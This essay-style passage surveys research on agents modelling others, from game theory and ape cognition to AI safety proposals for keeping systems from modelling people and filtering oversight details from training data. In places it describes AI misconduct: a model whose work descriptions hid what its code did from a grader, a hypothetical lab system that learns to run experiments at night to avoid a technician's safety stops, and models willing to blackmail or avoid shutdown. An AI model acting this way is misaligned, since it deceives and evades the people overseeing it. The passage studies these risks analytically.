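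People do not always give in as the simulated opponents did. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortionate opponents outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous ones, because people refused to cooperate fully even though this lowered their own scores. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew that their opponent was a computer, and extortion earned more than generosity. This fits Press and Dyson's remark, since there is little point in holding out for better terms from a program. But the longer games may also have given people more time to learn that cooperating raised their scores.

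### Whether apes read minds or behaviour

The question of whether any other animal has a theory of mind goes back to a 1978 article about chimpanzees by the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff. When a low-ranking chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food, it prefers food that the dominant cannot see. It might understand what its rival sees, or it might only have learned to avoid food that a dominant is facing, an ability sceptics call behaviour reading.

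The standard test of a theory of mind is whether someone can predict the actions of a person with a false belief. For example, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Apes failed such tests for many years, but they have passed in several more recent studies, including *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*. In a 2016 study, for instance, apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly believed an object to be. But a behaviour reader could do this too, by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

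The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed what is now known as the goggles test to distinguish an animal that understands what others see from one that only responds to their behaviour. The animal first learns whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, then watches someone else use the same object. The other's behaviour is the same whether or not the object is see-through, so the animal has to rely on its own experience to judge what the other can see.

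Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, gave this test to 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Half were introduced to a white cloth barrier that they could see through from close up, and the other half to an opaque one that looked the same from a distance. All then watched a film in which a character in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. While the man was behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box and then took it away. When the man came back, he reached between the boxes for six seconds.

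During those seconds, the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the first box, where the man would wrongly expect to find the object. The apes that had seen through the barrier showed no preference. A simple rule that people search where they last saw something can't explain the difference, because both groups saw the same film and had never seen anyone else use the barrier.

The result is fairly fragile. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the reach, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Other researchers have had trouble replicating results from this kind of looking test in people. Chimpanzees had also failed earlier versions in which they could beg from a person wearing a see-through or an opaque visor, though they passed one in which they could steal food from a competitor. Dogs seem to lack the ability, according to *Dogs do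 not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

A more fundamental objection, which Kano and colleagues accept as possible, is that the apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight. They could then apply a more elaborate rule, that people look for things in the last place to which they had a clear line of sight, without thinking about what the man believes.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for whether an agent needs an agent model. An ape that uses the elaborate rule still has an agent model, because it uses information about how people habitually search to predict what a particular person will do. Its model represents habits instead of beliefs. The goggles test is therefore fairly good evidence that apes have agent models of some kind, whichever side is right about mind reading. It does not show what apes need these models for, since the apes tested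 had nothing to gain from predicting the man correctly.

### Partners in a simulated kitchen

Experimenters who train a network can control what the agent stands to gain. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained model-free agents to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make as many soups as they can in a small kitchen. The two jobs are putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The agent's network had a general-purpose memory but no part designed to represent a partner, and the agent earned reward only for the team's cooking.

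The partners were programs that differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job. In training, their waits ranged from one to nine steps. The agent always had to wait two. It could tell its partner which job to do at any moment, so it benefited from finding out what each partner was good at. Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested the agent with new combinations of waits in five kitchens.

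The agent made more soup than a network without a memory, and more than one that had trained with a single partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at. In another experiment, a partner that was quick with ingredients and slow at serving was replaced halfway through by one with the opposite strengths. Production fell sharply, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job.

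Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, using recordings with 46 partners. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agent worked with each partner.

The title's condition, "only when it matters", comes from a comparison with agents that met the same variety of partners but could not tell them what to do. Probes could read much less about the partner from these agents' memories, less even than from the memories of agents trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues also report that when they made the agent itself faster, so that it could do most of the cooking alone, it settled on a way of working that did not depend on its partner.

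They did not edit the agent's memory to see whether it would then give its partner a different job, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player's plans, so the evidence that the agent uses the information is indirect. Its choice of jobs did follow the partner's speeds. The model is also very limited, since it covers only how fast a partner works, not what the partner wants or believes, and every partner did as it was told.

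In a last experiment, the agent was blind and received information only about its own square, the direction it faced and what it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients, and ranged from perfectly skilled to moving completely at random. Agents trained with a variety of partners made 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that these agents model their partners too. But a blind agent might do well just by trying to serve soup and fetching ingredients whenever there was none, which would require a memory of the last few steps but no information about the partner.

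The study shows that a system can develop a model of other agents even if nobody built a component for it or rewarded accurate predictions about others. Proposals to keep AI systems from modelling people may therefore need to do more than leave out such a component.

### Rivals and learners

Modelling other agents is also of limited use against some rivals. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained agents to compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid where fog hid distant objects. Some agents had a component that predicted which food the opponent was heading for. On a map where walls separated the food, agents with this component got at least 95% of the score expected between equal players, while agents without it got 77% to 88%.

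The advantage disappeared when food was plentiful, and also against an opponent that only chased the agent, because the agent already knew where that opponent was going. Petran and Edelkamp then switched off the predictions after training. On the map with plentiful food, agents trained with the predictions still did well, while some of those trained without them had failed to learn properly. An agent model can therefore help partly by making learning more reliable, and the agent may be able to act without it afterward.

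Inferring what an opponent is like can make an agent easier to exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on prisoner's dilemmas lasting 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple program with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the networks which kind of opponent they were facing, so they learned to infer it from the opponent's moves and find the best response within a single game. A second network, trained against a frozen copy of one of these networks, learned to extort it.

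But when two networks that had learned extortion trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated. Networks that trained on the full mixture of opponents also learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues told the networks at the start who the opponent was, or removed the simple programs from training, the networks learned to defect. So the networks learned to cooperate only when they had to find out for themselves whom they were playing, even though the ability to find this out had made the earlier networks vulnerable.

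### What the recent theorems require

The theorem by Richens and colleagues treats other agents as part of the environment. If a cleaner moves a trolley to the left with a fixed probability of 0.7 whenever the delivery robot approaches, the theorem treats that probability in the same way as the chance of the sticky door opening. An examiner could recover both from the choices of a sufficiently capable robot. The robot would have an implicit model of the cleaner's habits, but not of what the cleaner wants. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, so it does not apply if the cleaner learns from meeting the robot.

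Nayebi proves that if an agent works under several sets of conditions that call for different choices, and does well enough, its memory must keep track of which set it is in. Other agents are not part of the theorem, but a series of cooks with different strengths is a natural example of such conditions. The kitchen experiment also fits Nayebi's point about distinctions that goals never test, since an agent that can't direct its partner has less reason to distinguish a fast server from a slow one.

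*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that are learning about one another. To predict a rival who is trying to predict you, you also have to predict yourself. The paper therefore modifies AIXI, whose hypotheses left out the agent itself, so that each hypothesis describes a universe that includes the agent and everyone else. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, these idealised agents learn to predict one another correctly, and each settles on a policy that is close to the best according to its own beliefs. When two copies of the same agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and so cooperate. This shows what agents could achieve by modelling one another, but not that a capable agent has to model others.

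The closest thing to a proof that an agent needs information about others comes from work on exploiting learners. A player might try to steer a learner towards the outcome the player could get by committing to the best strategy in advance. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that this is impossible in general if the player can assume only that the learner has no long-run regret, but possible with further assumptions about how the learner learns. Even complete knowledge of the learner may not be enough in practice, since *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* shows that finding the best long-term plan against a known learner can be computationally hard.

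## Whether AI systems should be kept from modelling people

The agent in the simulated kitchen learned how fast its partners worked because this helped it make more soup. Similarly, an AI system could often pursue its goals better if it could predict the people who instruct it, check it and can switch it off. Some AI safety researchers have therefore considered building systems that are very capable but can model people only crudely or not at all.

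### Three proposals

One version comes from Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and others explained ideas about AI. Arbital uses "genie" to mean an AI system that carries out limited tasks for its users. Its *Behaviorist genie* describes one that may learn anything about materials and machines but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Such a genie might be allowed to predict that people will leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, but not to work out which of its programmers would ignore the alarm and why. The restriction would also cover other AI systems and possibly the genie itself, which should make it harder for the genie to improve its own design.

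In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant asked researchers to put more work into making AI safe without "human models", though they did not offer a design for doing so. By human models they chiefly meant models of how people judge things, such as a program that predicts whether a person would approve of a described outcome. At the time, nearly all practical safety research began by building in such a model, because it aimed to teach systems what people want.

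In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described "STEM AI", a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internal workings to check that it never reasons about anything else. Unlike the genie, which may know that people exist, STEM AI would ideally never have occasion to consider them.

### Fooling the people who check

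A swindler has to know what the victim wants and what they won't check. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI system would likewise find it much easier to hide its activities or manipulate people if it had a good psychological model of them. They add that a system that models people accurately differs only slightly in design from one that uses those models to manipulate them, so a programming error could turn the first into the second.

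Deception doesn't always need a model of the victim, though. The flower of a bee orchid looks and smells enough like a female bee that males try to mate with it and carry away its pollen. The orchid has no information about what bees want. Natural selection kept the flowers that fooled bees, and training can likewise keep behaviour that happens to fool the people who give the rewards. But an orchid can't try something else when a bee loses interest. Keeping an AI system from modelling people should therefore do more to prevent deception that the system plans and adapts than deception that training has selected.

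Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system models people. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport, and planners judge the results. Of every 100 plans the system could produce, 20 are good, and all of these look good to the planners. If the system has learned only about transport, perhaps one in twenty of the bad plans also looks good, so 24 plans look good and 83% of those are good. If it has also learned what planners approve of, three-quarters of the bad plans might look good, so 80 plans look good and only 25% of those are good. The planners' approval is much weaker evidence of a good plan in the second case, even though they are equally careful in both.

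In a recent case, an automatic grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's work as cheating. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2's descriptions of that work, the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, which hid what the code did. This does not establish that Fable 5.2 had predicted how a reader would react, but a system that could predict this would be better able to write such misleading descriptions.

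Even if a system does not model people, their check on its plans is not fully independent. Suppose engineers repair the system whenever planners reject a flawed plan, and the planners then review its plans again. Over many rounds, this process favours systems whose flaws the planners miss. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but they expect the effect to be weaker because the selection happens only once per round of repairs. A system that models the planners can predict, for every plan it considers, whether they would miss its flaws.

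Another worry about letting AI systems model people is that bugs could make this knowledge harmful. An error that reverses the objective of a puzzle-solving system only stops it from solving puzzles, but the same error in a system that has learned what people value would make it pursue what they most want to avoid. Even if the system works correctly, somebody could try to make it comply by threatening to do things that people hate.

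### Simulated people

The third reason for withholding human models is moral. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating beings that exist only inside a computation. To predict how a patient will take bad news, a system might run a simulation so detailed that it shares whatever makes patients matter morally. If the system tried out a thousand ways of breaking the news, it might create and delete a thousand frightened people. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that mind crime is more likely if a system models humans than if it doesn't.

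Useful predictions usually need much less detail, as with Dennett's eavesdropper and the bottle of wine, so the behaviourist genie may use simple models. But its designers would need to know which models are simple enough. Arbital suggests a "nonperson predicate", a test that approves a computation only if it is certainly not a person, but nobody has a test that is both safe and useful. One that approved only pocket calculators would be safe but would leave the genie unable to do anything useful, while one that approved everything except a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might allow suffering in some other form.

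A system that models nobody might still have experiences of its own. Arbital treats mind crime in the genie's internal processes as a separate problem, which a ban on simulating humans would not solve.

### Serving people without understanding them

Most useful work is for people, so it is hard to do without modelling them. A transport plan depends on when people travel, how far they will walk and what they can afford. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that nobody knows how to turn a person's vague wish into a precise task without modelling that person. A precise task also tends to leave out things that people care about, as it did for the homeowner with the frozen pipes. A system that understood people might have guessed that the homeowner wanted the pipes intact.

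Some oversight would also become harder. If people regularly read a system's reasoning and correct it, their corrections show what they notice and what they miss. A developer who wants the system to learn nothing about its overseers has to give up some of these corrections, which might have made the system safer.

Hubinger thought STEM AI could still be very valuable, because problems such as protein folding need no knowledge of human minds. But it could not help make other AI systems safe, since that work is largely about what people want. It might even make things worse by giving people the technology to build more powerful systems without a better understanding of how to control them.

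In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons for not giving the genie much attention yet. He thought it would be shocking if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that people could control except when it thought about them. He thought such a flaw would suggest a deeper problem that would cause trouble in some other way. The first reason has held up well. The second is a strong objection to trying to make a hostile system safe by keeping it ignorant of people, but it doesn't answer the argument about checking, because a system with no hostile aims can still learn to produce plans that look better than they are.

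Keeping AI systems from modelling people can also make accidents more likely. A warehouse robot may not stop in time if it treats a worker as just another moving obstacle and can't predict where they are about to step. And something can do enormous harm to people without any model of them, as smallpox did.

### How the missing model could return

Information about people is hard to keep out of training data. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who chose them. Text written by other AI systems can also carry such information, because those systems learned from people. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, examined odd traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from example answers written by another model, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario.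 Leaving out the examples for some small sets of questions did not remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers to those questions did. A developer who used a language model to write physics exercises might therefore also pass on traits of that model that are unrelated to physics.

Tools can make up for what the training data leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The review objects that a system with little situational awareness could still do harm if its surroundings supplied what it lacked, for instance through leaked passwords or overly broad access to tools. It adds that single-session tests miss what a system with lasting memory may learn over many sessions.

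A capable agent may also develop a model of people by itself. If people often interrupt its work, it can do more by predicting the interruptions. Like the kitchen agent, it might learn to do this without a component built to predict them. Hubinger noted that even a STEM AI, which thinks only about science, could design a second system that thinks about other things. He suggested either preventing STEM AI from planning at all or keeping it myopic. Arbital considers having people approve every new subject before the genie models it, but a genie that proposed one each second would soon overwhelm them.

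### A system that designs pipe coatings

Suppose a company trains a system on crystal structures, chemical reactions and measurements of materials, and removes everything about people. The company then asks it for a coating that will protect water pipes from corrosion for fifty years. The system proposes recipes, a simulator scores them, and chemists make and test the highest-scoring ones.

This arrangement avoids several dangers. The system gives the chemists a recipe and some predicted measurements, and doesn't write a persuasive report to suit their tastes. It has no information about inspectors, so it can't plan to behave differently when they are present. It also has no reason to simulate anybody. If a coating survives the chemists' tests, that is good evidence that the coating works.

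But the first recipe might contain lead, which manufacturers used in anti-rust paints for many years. Nothing in the training data connects lead in drinking water with harm. The company could ban lead, but the next recipe might contain some other poison. It could add tables of toxic doses, but these contain information about human bodies, though not about minds. The behaviourist genie could have these tables, but a strict version of STEM AI could not.

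Keeping a system from modelling people would leave other dangers. Even a system with no model of its testers can pass a test without doing the task, since a recipe may score well only because of a fault in the simulator. A customer could also ask for a better explosive instead of a coating.

The company might then let the system run the laboratory furnace and reward it for finding good coatings over several months. In the furnace log, very hot experiments often stop early on weekdays but never at night. The system starts scheduling them at night, and more of them finish. A technician had been stopping them because they were unsafe. The system now has a crude agent model of the technician's habits and has learned to avoid supervision, even though it has no concept of a supervisor.

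### Filtering what models read

Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether a system will model people. They expected training on human text and video to produce models of people much more often than training in an artificial virtual world. The developers of the leading systems chose human text, so their systems learn about people from the start, along with a great deal about AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that research into whether developers can prevent situational awareness is at an early stage.

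The original proposals now apply mainly to specialised systems. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes biological models that are smaller than the leading language models and learn almost entirely from biological data. Their training data is close to that of STEM AI. AISI is concerned that people could misuse these models, as with the explosive.

Researchers have tried to remove narrower subjects from the training data of general models. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This cut a model's lead over random guessing on a test of such knowledge by a third and left its useful abilities intact. The method seems to work better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words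 and word fragments instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models did about as well on the forbidden subject as unfiltered ones trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the older proposals by removing most discussion of AI from a model's training data. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems that do. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then gave them thousands of situations in which an AI assistant must choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and one trained on filtered text 31%. A third model was trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which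 made up about 1% of its training data. It chose the bad action 9% of the time, and 6% on questions about situations the documents had not covered.

The experiment tested small models on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how a capable agent would act. But training text about AI did affect the models' answers, and adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. O'Brien, one of the researchers, says this is why they did not make filtering a central recommendation. Their filter flagged about 9% of the training text to remove one recent subject. People appear in so much writing that filtering them out would leave far less text for training.

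Other researchers want to hide only how developers oversee their models. In a later experiment, O'Brien and three colleagues removed information useful for subverting oversight. Their models knew much less of this information but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, which Tice published as Cam (2026), proposes that companies also filter out details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods. Models have begun to reason about how training will change them, and this reasoning should be less useful to a model that lacks those details. Tice admits that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

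Experiments on other subjects suggest that the effects of filtering may not last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed almost as good at predicting others, but further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about 80 dollars, even in the largest model. O'Brien (2026) warns that people can also give a model the missing information while it works. Readers of his posts added that a clever enough model could work out much of it from general knowledge.

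These results matter most for models that anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model private can prevent outsiders from retraining it, but the model may still find descriptions of its own oversight if it can search the web or read the company's files. A model kept from learning about its oversight would also be less useful to researchers who want its help in designing better oversight, which is a smaller version of the problem Hubinger saw in STEM AI.
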